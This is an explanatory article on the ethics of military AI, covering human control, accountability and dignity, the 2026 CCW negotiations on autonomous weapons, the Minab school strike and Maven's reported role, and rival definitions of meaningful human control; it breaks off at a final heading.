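# Ethics of military AI: open research questions on human control, accountability and dignity

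## What are the three questions about AI in war?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed a trained person's eye or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite image, ranking possible targets or steering a drone. The ethical debate centres on the use of force and involves three questions, usually labelled control, accountability and dignity. Do people keep real control over whom and what their forces attack? When an attack goes wrong, can anyone fairly be held accountable? Is a person wronged when a machine selects them for death, even where the law would have allowed a soldier to make the same choice? People already raise these questions about real attacks, including the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

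Armed forces use AI for much more than weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists command, intelligence, autonomous vehicles, logistics, training and office work among the military uses of AI. Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems raise special questions about killing, unlike software that predicts when a truck engine will fail.

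### Weapons that select and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli armed drone several decades old. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles, searches for signals from air-defence radars and dives into a radar it detects. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. As the Harpy's age suggests, a weapon can be autonomous without recent advances in AI.

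A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines satellite images, drone video and other feeds on a single map, marks objects that its algorithms classify as possible targets, and lets staff send a target for approval and match it to a weapon.

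The difference is whether a person decides on the particular target. It has little to do with how advanced the software is, and it doesn't depend on how much thought goes into an attack. An officer who approves a long list of recommendations at a few seconds each may exercise less judgement than a crew that sends a Harpy over empty desert with one known radar site.

It is hard to establish to what extent autonomous weapons are already in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, treats them as a present reality in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In the same month, August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. Both statements can be true. Some autonomous weapons, such as the Harpy,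 target equipment, though the equipment's crew may also die. Use against people is also difficult to confirm, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether an operator picked the target.

### The targeting cycle and the law

Militaries organise attacks as a targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and its assessment. Suppose a commander wants to stop rocket fire from a town.

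1. **Finding.** Analysts search images, intercepted signals and reports. AI can scan far more of this material than they can, and it flags a shape beside a warehouse that resembles a rocket launcher.
2. **Checking.** Staff compare the flag with other sources and with lists of protected places such as hospitals. Software can merge these records, though if one of them is out of date the merged picture will be wrong as well.
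3. **Planning.** Staff estimate how many civilians are nearby and choose a weapon, an angle and a time. Software can model the blast and suggest options.
4. **Approval.** A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, accepts or rejects the target.
5. **Strike.** A crew fires, or launches a weapon that completes the attack by itself.
6. **Assessment.** Analysts study new images to see what the strike hit. AI can compare the pictures before and after, and the findings shape the next round.

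Decision-support software can be used at every step of targeting while a person still approves the attack. With an autonomous weapon, the commander approves a type of target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon finds and checks targets itself after launch. Human judgement remains, but it comes earlier and covers a class of possible targets instead of one specific target and its surroundings.

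International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies throughout the cycle. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions states the three rules that matter most here.

- **Distinction:** attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. They may attack a tank in a market square, but not the market.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They may not flatten a full apartment block to destroy one parked supply truck.
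- **Precautions:** attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. If a weapons factory empties at night and waiting costs little, they should strike at night.

Proportionality and precautions are both judged by what the attacker expected, or could have found out, at the time of the decision, so the outcome alone neither proves a violation nor excuses a reckless attack. This gives legal weight to the ICRC's main factual claim about autonomous weapons, that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck", nor when or where. A commander who lacks that knowledge can hardly weigh the civilian harm of a particular attack. Defenders of such weapons can answer that the commander only needs to know enough about the launch as a whole, and that a narrow target type, a small area and a short flight can make this possible. That answer is good for a radar-hunting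 drone over open sea, but much weaker for a weapon that looks for armed men in a town, where a policeman or a farmer with a rifle may fit the target profile.

AI could also help attackers to obey the rules. Persi Paoli and colleagues see potential in software that builds detailed proportionality assessments into a commander's planning. But they warn that poor or biased data can lead to unlawful harm, and that systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect may hinder investigations. So a tool that improves a decision may also make it harder to reconstruct how that decision was made.

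### How control, accountability and dignity connect

Many philosophers and lawyers hold that accountability requires control, because people can fairly be blamed only for what they could foresee and influence. On this view, a commander who had no way of predicting that a weapon would attack an ambulance has a defence. The engineer who wrote the code years earlier, without a particular battle in mind, seems to have a stronger one, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Writers on the subject use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine was the means of a wrong and no person can fairly be blamed for it.

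Control does not guarantee accountability, however. An officer may have had complete control over a strike and still face no inquiry because the military closed the case or never opened one. A government could also try to secure accountability without control by naming an officer who answers for every launch, whatever the weapon does. Researchers disagree about whether that would close the accountability gap or only supply a scapegoat.

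Dignity is a separate question because the other arguments for human control seem to depend on how well machines perform. If a weapon mistook civilians for fighters less often than soldiers do, anyone who wanted human control only to prevent mistakes would have a reason to give it up, since keeping it would lead to more deaths. The accountability argument would still apply, but there would be fewer wrongs to answer for. The dignity argument is supposed to hold however accurate the weapon becomes. On this view, people have a claim to have another human being recognise them as human before deciding to kill them, and software that matches sensor data to a profile cannot do this. Sceptics point out that an artillery shell cannot recognise anyone either, and that a person under fire may care more about surviving than about who or what made the decision.

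These disagreements call for different kinds of work. Some questions are empirical, such as how often officers under time pressure reject a wrong recommendation, or whether AI-assisted strikes kill fewer civilians. Experiments or records could answer these. Others are conceptual, such as how much a person must understand for a decision to be their own. Experiments can't settle that, but they can show that tired people are unable to meet a proposed standard. Institutional questions include who keeps the logs, who may read them and who has the power to act on what they contain.

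Debates often treat the three questions as one. A common assurance, for example, is that a human approved every target. To judge it, one needs to know whether the officer examined the evidence or merely clicked, which is an empirical question. One also needs a view on how much examination is enough, and someone outside the chain of command needs access to the record. Militaries hold most of the relevant data, so outsiders usually can't answer the empirical question until the institutional question of access is settled.

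### Where the diplomacy stands

States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. It has 128 states parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. These talks largely leave out decision-support systems. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, multilateral discussion of military AI was limited to autonomous weapons until recently, and the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general only in December 2024.

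The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, in which diplomats and specialists prepare proposals, spent thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a set of elements for a possible instrument, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgement, and list measures on risk and accountability. On each of the three concerns of the ethical debate, however, the text had lost material or was still incomplete. At a preparatory meeting days later, recorded in an automatic, unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Panama regretted that the text had lost guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, along with ethical considerations. France counted the practical implementation of accountability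 among the unfinished topics.

Treaty supporters wanted the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, to turn the elements into a mandate to negotiate. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described two plans from October. A group of seven countries proposed twenty-five days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027, while Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed fifteen days a year for two years and a draft by 2028.

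The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news service, it gave the expert group a mandate to elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but left the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until after the drafting. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

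The new wording still goes further than the old. According to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, the previous mandate asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature. The group must now write the instrument itself. But both the text and its legal form require consensus, which gives an opponent two further chances to stop a treaty.

**Russia** holds that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says he sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions and expects the technology to bring humanitarian advantages. He calls human control an important element of compliance, but wants each state to decide what forms and methods of control to use.

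**The United States** praised the September text, especially its paragraphs on control and human judgement. It asked for several more years of expert work on how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily exchanging information about their practice. Jurist reported that at the conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

A majority of participating governments maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Sources differ on how much support it has. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts all 98 as supporters in its title, whereas Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Ziegler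 (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, cites a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries favour negotiating a ban. Being open to talks is a much weaker position than wanting a ban. France, for example, said in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work towards any mandate that commanded consensus.

**The Red Cross** wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force, though the meaning of that phrase is disputed. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* covered the Red Cross's joint appeal with the UN Secretary-General in August. After the conference, ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the conference, called the same result a significant step forward.

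Russia and the Red Cross differ less on the principle of human control than their positions on a treaty suggest. They disagree about who defines human control and whether anyone outside a state could hold that state to the definition.

The same difficulty affects an agreement with China that the US government reported that month. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". Under the later, narrower wordings, a single strike by an autonomous weapon might need no human decision.

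Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect it. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Read broadly, Bessent's version would cover decision-support systems, which the Geneva mandate largely leaves out. It would also be easy to satisfy, since an officer who approves a machine's list without reading it is still involved in the ordinary sense of the word.

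## What happened in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least 157 people died, 123 of them children. US forces were using Palantir's decision-support software, the Maven Smart System, to work through their targets that day. People have argued ever since about whether the software, its data or the officers who used it failed.

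### The attack and its victims

The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, on land that had once belonged to the compound. The staff heard news of the war that morning and began to send the children home. Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian deaths, collected parents' accounts, and in many of them the first missile came half an hour or less after the first closure notice. Witnesses disagree about how soon the second missile followed. An injured teacher recalled less than a minute, but a Red Crescent doctor described the principal moving pupils to the prayer room and telephoning parents between the two strikes, which would have taken longer. The second missile hit the prayer room, and few of the children in it survived.

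Early death tolls were too high. In March, American newspapers reported at least 175 dead, and some outlets, citing Iranian state media, reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The figure of 168 was probably the total for everyone killed, since the Minab prosecutor used it that way in April when he cut the official count to 156. His list has 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, each identified by name. Its list has three more children than the prosecutor's and apparently leaves out the fetus and the driver, whose name Airwars couldn't establish. The Airwars count is safer to use because outsiders can check each name. Boys had classes on the school's ground floor, though many reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead.

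### Who fired the missiles

President Trump told reporters on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran", but the physical evidence suggested otherwise. Iranian state media showed fragments that experts found consistent with a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, although TIME (2026) could not verify where they were collected. The Pentagon had published footage of warships firing Tomahawks at Iran that day. ProPublica reported that the research group Bellingcat then authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting a site next to the school.

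On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the US responsible. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later quoted an unnamed official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In public the US government has said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. American responsibility is therefore well supported, though the government has never formally accepted it.

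### The reported chain of failures

The most detailed account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarized it in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. That summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and overreliance on AI as causes. Its headline goes further than the officials, who described AI as one cause among several.

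The error began in US databases, which had listed the compound as a military site for years. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 a wall separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so the entry that targeting staff relied on stayed the same. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the databases, did not directly address the flaws when asked and instead pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts' work.

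The old entry then passed quickly through the checking stage. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone spent on Minab, because many people worked in parallel and some targets may have been ready well before the war. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts, and that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either, after cuts that had left Central Command with one such specialist instead of ten.

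However, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The platform may have shown that the record was old, while Maven did not show that it was wrong. The warnings may also have appeared in a different program from the one staff trusted to catch errors. If officers dismissed a warning, the fault lies with them or with whoever set the pace, but if they waited for a warning that the software could not produce, the fault lies in design and training.

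Anyone can check the satellite images, but almost everything else in this chain comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reason to shift blame from their own unit to another unit or a contractor.

### How much did AI contribute?

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and Palantir took over the project, according to Democracy Now!. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military relied on Maven in the Iran war to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, puts the number of targets struck after one month at 13,000. Hudson, a critic of the system, writes that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes.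 If so, its use at Minab proves little by itself, since the military also used it for strikes that hit their intended targets.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a stronger claim, which it attributes to Bloomberg, that Maven recommended the school as a target. Maven could have done so without malfunctioning, because software that ranks sites from a database will rank a school as a military building if the database lists it as one.

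For the same reason, a widely quoted statistic about Maven has little bearing on this case. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. Those figures are more than two years old and measure object recognition in images. According to the available accounts, the error at Minab was wrong information about a building's use, not a mistake about its shape.

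It is also unclear whether a language model was involved. Some early coverage raised the suspicion that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, had played a part. A source close to the company told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know if or how the military had used the company's software to select targets. The source is anonymous and an interested party, and the chief executive's statement suggests that even a supplier may be unable to find out how its software was used.

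**Stale data and human error.** Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from old information. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison of new and old satellite photos. Without one, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Armed forces can evidently make this kind of mistake without Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan: one on a medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

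Palantir takes a similar position. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It may well be right about its responsibilities, but some Central Command staff reportedly believed that Maven did identify deficiencies. If a supplier and its users disagree about who performs a check, it may well not be done at all.

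**Pace and reliance on AI.** Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the system's output, so mistakes will follow. He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. The historian Kevin Baker, quoted by TechYes from an article in The Guardian, combines the two readings, saying that some people failed to update a database and others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

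Baker's version fits the reported facts best. The outdated record explains why the school was on the list, and the pace helps to explain why nobody removed it. A slower process might also have failed, since analysts had not corrected the entry during years of peacetime. But the compound was a fixed site, so it would still have been there if analysts had taken a day to check a recent photograph, although people and equipment inside might have moved. We can't tell whether AI made the difference without logs showing who opened the Minab file, for how long, which images they saw and what warnings appeared on the screen, and none of this information is public.

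David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its findings. A human probably did make the final decision, since Maven only recommends targets, but that does not show what that person had examined before approving this target.

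A few commentators suspect that the attack was deliberate. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report* argues that the missiles spared a medical clinic that had opened in the same complex barely a year earlier, so the planners must have had current information. This is weak evidence, because an analyst could have updated the record for one building and missed another, much as the 2019 correction went astray. Airwars also records damage to a pharmacy next to the school, and the prosecutor listed a technician from the adjacent clinic among the dead. Without the review, though, outsiders cannot rule out a deliberate attack.

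### The inquiry and the changes to targeting

The formal US investigation opened in March. An unnamed official told NPR that it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). By June it was in its final stages (WMAL, 2026), and in July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A bipartisan group of senators later moved to freeze 75% of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over the unredacted investigations into civilian harm.

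In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, but officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor found on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, that the Pentagon had still not released the report.

Outside organizations have reached conclusions without access to the American records. Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war and could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". A United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths and, according to EconoTimes, cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. "Grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require to convict someone.

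The military has changed its procedures without waiting for publication. Central Command has tightened its targeting rules and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, search for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats the update as a tacit admission, but Maven may have lacked these functions because no customer had ordered them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent such harm and so do not get them.

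Whether the new check would have saved the school depends on which sources it compares. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and refer any anomaly to a person. That might well have caught the error at Minab, where the playground was visible from space. A check limited to the main military database would have approved the target, because the entry there was consistent and the analyst's correction was stored elsewhere. The update could also deepen the reliance that officials described to Bloomberg, since staff reportedly counted on Maven to catch old intelligence even before it had this function and now have more reason to.

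Lewis argues that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, because a military that does not assess its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. Neither Central Command nor Palantir appears to have published how often the new check finds or misses a wrong target.

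## What counts as human control?

A person probably approved the strike on the school in Minab, but whether that person controlled it depends on what control requires. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers, lawyers and armed forces have proposed at least seven tests. Some apply to the officer at the screen, others to the weapon or the organisation that built and launched it, and the same attack can pass one test and fail another.

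### The first conditions

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. Article 36 is a British organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. It demanded such control over individual attacks, and later that year it set out three requirements in a memo. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, so failing to press a veto button would not count. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

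The word "individual" makes this test strict. A Harpy's crew would struggle to meet it because nobody chooses the particular radar that the weapon attacks. Article 36 (2024) still treats this lack of choice as the underlying problem with autonomous weapons, whose users set only a general target profile.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre started from how soldiers control existing weapons and named three components. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. The second is that they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The third is that designers, testers and trainers have done their work well enough for operators to control the weapon effectively. This third component places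 part of the control away from the battlefield. A soldier who fires a homing missile cannot steer it and may not know how its seeker works, but can rely on the people who tested it.

Both tests ask for "adequate" or "sufficient" information and leave open how much that is.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more general theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). As Liu and Xu explain, the theory builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it is their own and responds to reasons, especially strong ones. For example, a driver who would brake for a child is in control even when driving out of habit, but not when a seizure makes their foot jerk.

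Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to people and machines together, and they set two conditions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. One way to test this is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether the system's behaviour changes. Suppose a weapon is about to attack a tank and the crew climb out with their hands raised. The weapon tracks the reason against killing people who surrender if it would now hold its fire, but not if it reacts only to the heat of the engine.

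The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An engineer who understands only the software and a commander who understands only their own responsibility do not together satisfy the condition.

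Neither condition requires anyone to intervene at the moment of the strike. A weapon without an operator could in principle be under meaningful human control, and an officer pressing a button to approve a strike might not be enough to provide it. The weak point is the choice of reasons, since people's reasons can conflict. A commander may want speed, a lawyer may want another check, and the people in the building want to live. Software cannot track all of these at once, so someone has to decide which reasons count before anyone can test for tracking.

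### Limits, organisations and commanders

Military lawyers and diplomats often prefer conditions that a crew can set before launch. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), proposed limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Such limits let users foresee the effects of an attack without knowing the particular target. A crew can list nearly everything a weapon might hit if it searches for tanks for twenty minutes over a valley they have just surveyed, but not if it searches over a motorway for a whole day.

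The type of target matters because some objects change their status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. A warship or a military radar is much less likely to become civilian in the meantime. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, and to ban those that target people.

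Merel Ekelhof, who studied how air forces plan strikes, questioned the focus on the last person in the chain. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that militaries already distribute control across the targeting cycle. A pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb at coordinates that other people chose, without seeing the target. If the pilot alone had to supply meaningful control, many ordinary air strikes would lack it. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist, and her colleagues (2025) look beyond the targeting cycle to the system's whole life, from design and testing to use and review. On this view, many decisions together produce control, and the question about any one person is what they contribute to it.

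The United States has avoided the word "control". Its 2023 Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". It also calls for realistic testing and for weapons that stop or request new instructions if they cannot stay within the time and area the commander intended. But it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have told the UN group that the right level differs between weapons, battlefields and even functions of one weapon. That is probably true, but it leaves the military to set the standard by which others would judge it.

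In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control". They argue that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. They draw on Australian military doctrine, in which command is broader than control. Command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is authority over how others carry out orders. Many Western forces also practise mission command, in which a superior states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues propose that people direct autonomous systems in a similar way.

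However, mission command depends on trust in subordinates, and the paper itself rates several of the doctrine's principles as only partly applicable to machines. A lieutenant ordered to shell a hospital can refuse, and a court can punish one who obeys, but software offers neither safeguard. If a commander gives software the same freedom as a lieutenant, the chain of command loses a person who could refuse such an order.

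### Three minutes to approve a target

Suppose an officer has three minutes to approve an attack on a building that software has identified as an enemy command post. A team at headquarters configured the software months ago, and the army tested it. Her training covered the screen but not the databases behind it. She sees a recent image, a summary of intercepted radio traffic and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby, but not when anyone last confirmed what the building is used for. She is free to reject the target and will answer for her decision.

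| Account | Is control present? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Doubtful | She takes a positive action and is accountable, but lacks information that bears directly on the target. |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Possibly | Testing and training can make up for her not knowing the settings. She still needs enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. |
| Tracking | Only if a change of use would change the outcome | If the building had become a clinic, the software or the officer would have to notice. |
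| Tracing | Not through her | She accepts responsibility without understanding the software. Someone at headquarters might meet both requirements. |
| Limits on target, area and time | Yes | One building and one approved strike leave little doubt about what the weapon will hit. |
| Control over the whole life of the system | Yes, if the earlier steps worked | Her approval is one check among many, and others may have verified the building. |
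| US standard | Probably | The design leaves the decision to her, and the military judges which level of judgement is appropriate. |
| Meaningful human command | Yes, if a commander set the aim and the limits | The commander holds the responsibility, and she carries out part of the plan. |

The tests that focus on the officer raise doubts, while those that focus on the organisation or the weapon are easier to satisfy. If the building is a school and the database is out of date, as at Minab, two of the favourable verdicts still hold, because the limits are in place and the design leaves the decision to the officer. Tracking fails because neither she nor the software responds to the most important fact, that the building is a school. Control over the system's whole life also fails, because an earlier step went wrong and no later step caught the error.

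More time would not necessarily help. If she had thirty minutes instead of three but the same screen, she would know no more about how the building was used. She might learn enough in three minutes if she could phone an analyst who had just checked. A time limit is therefore a poor definition of control, although experiments can show how quickly people under pressure stop examining the information in front of them.

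### What the human is there to do

One reason these tests disagree so much, according to the philosopher Jovana Davidovic in *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* (2023), is that people demand human control without saying what it is for. She identifies five common purposes: safety and precision; responsibility and accountability; morality and dignity; democratic engagement and consent; and the stability of institutions. Each purpose would put people in a different place and give them a different task.

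If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, a person may be most useful away from the approval screen. The army could employ more analysts to correct the database, and it should drop the officer's review if her interventions made the results worse. For accountability, she would need real authority to refuse, enough knowledge to be fairly blamed and a record of what she saw. Neither arrangement would satisfy someone concerned with dignity, who would want her to consider the people in the building as people before she agreed to kill them. Democratic consent has little to do with the officer and might require a parliament to decide whether the army may use such software, and for what.

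One person can serve several purposes, but a design that helps her serve one can hinder another. An officer who must give each person real consideration will approve fewer strikes an hour, and she might miss the moment when the street outside is empty. A detailed log helps investigators but may encourage her to write defensively instead of looking again at the image. Davidovic's point also helps explain how two experts can agree on every fact about the three-minute approval and still disagree about whether it is "meaningful". They may want the officer there for different reasons.

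### The wording before the UN group

The expert group's drafts show how states moved between these ideas. In November 2024 the text still prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's chair asked whether people could exercise that control indirectly, for instance before the system selects its target.

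By December 2025 the ban had become a general requirement. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", the draft said, to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then listed what states should do:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations;
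- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including through the limits described above;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- ensure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that these duties did not make a lack of control a ground for prohibition. A ban would make a weapon that nobody can control unlawful whatever else its owner does, whereas a state with a duty to take measures can argue that it took them. The December draft did, however, prohibit using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. This prohibition covers many of the same weapons,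 but not a predictable weapon that leaves people nothing to judge.

The wording changed again in the group's final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records a debate about replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel favoured the new order because the old one could suggest that a human must control the system continuously. Portugal had insisted that control be inherently human. The United Kingdom replied that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require. On the British reading, the change lets technical devices, such as a boundary that a drone cannot cross, supply some of the control while a person supplies the judgement. Greece accepted the change because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control.

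The chair presented the adopted report to states the following week and described a requirement of control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. The group had long since dropped the word "meaningful" from its main formula. UNODA (2026) lists a side event, held during the group's last session, with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

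In Davidovic's terms, the main purpose of control in the UN wording is compliance with the law. Article 36 (2025) called this link between control and compliance central to the whole text and wanted states to keep it. The link has a drawback for anyone who values human control for its own sake, because if a machine one day complied with the law as reliably as a good officer, the wording would give less reason to keep the officer.

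The text also barely addresses the officer with three minutes. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the final definition covers weapons that can select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and her approval is an intervention. A July 2024 draft included a sentence that treated weapons needing only "nominal human input" after activation as autonomous. Article 36 supported it as a way to close a loophole, but it was no longer in the December 2025 text.

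Another loophole may have narrowed. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If the officer's software could send targets straight to a drone once someone switched off the approval step, the software and drone together might count as an autonomous weapon even while she approves every strike. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that planners themselves have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon clearly stays within the definition only in the second case.

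### Too vague, or too strict?

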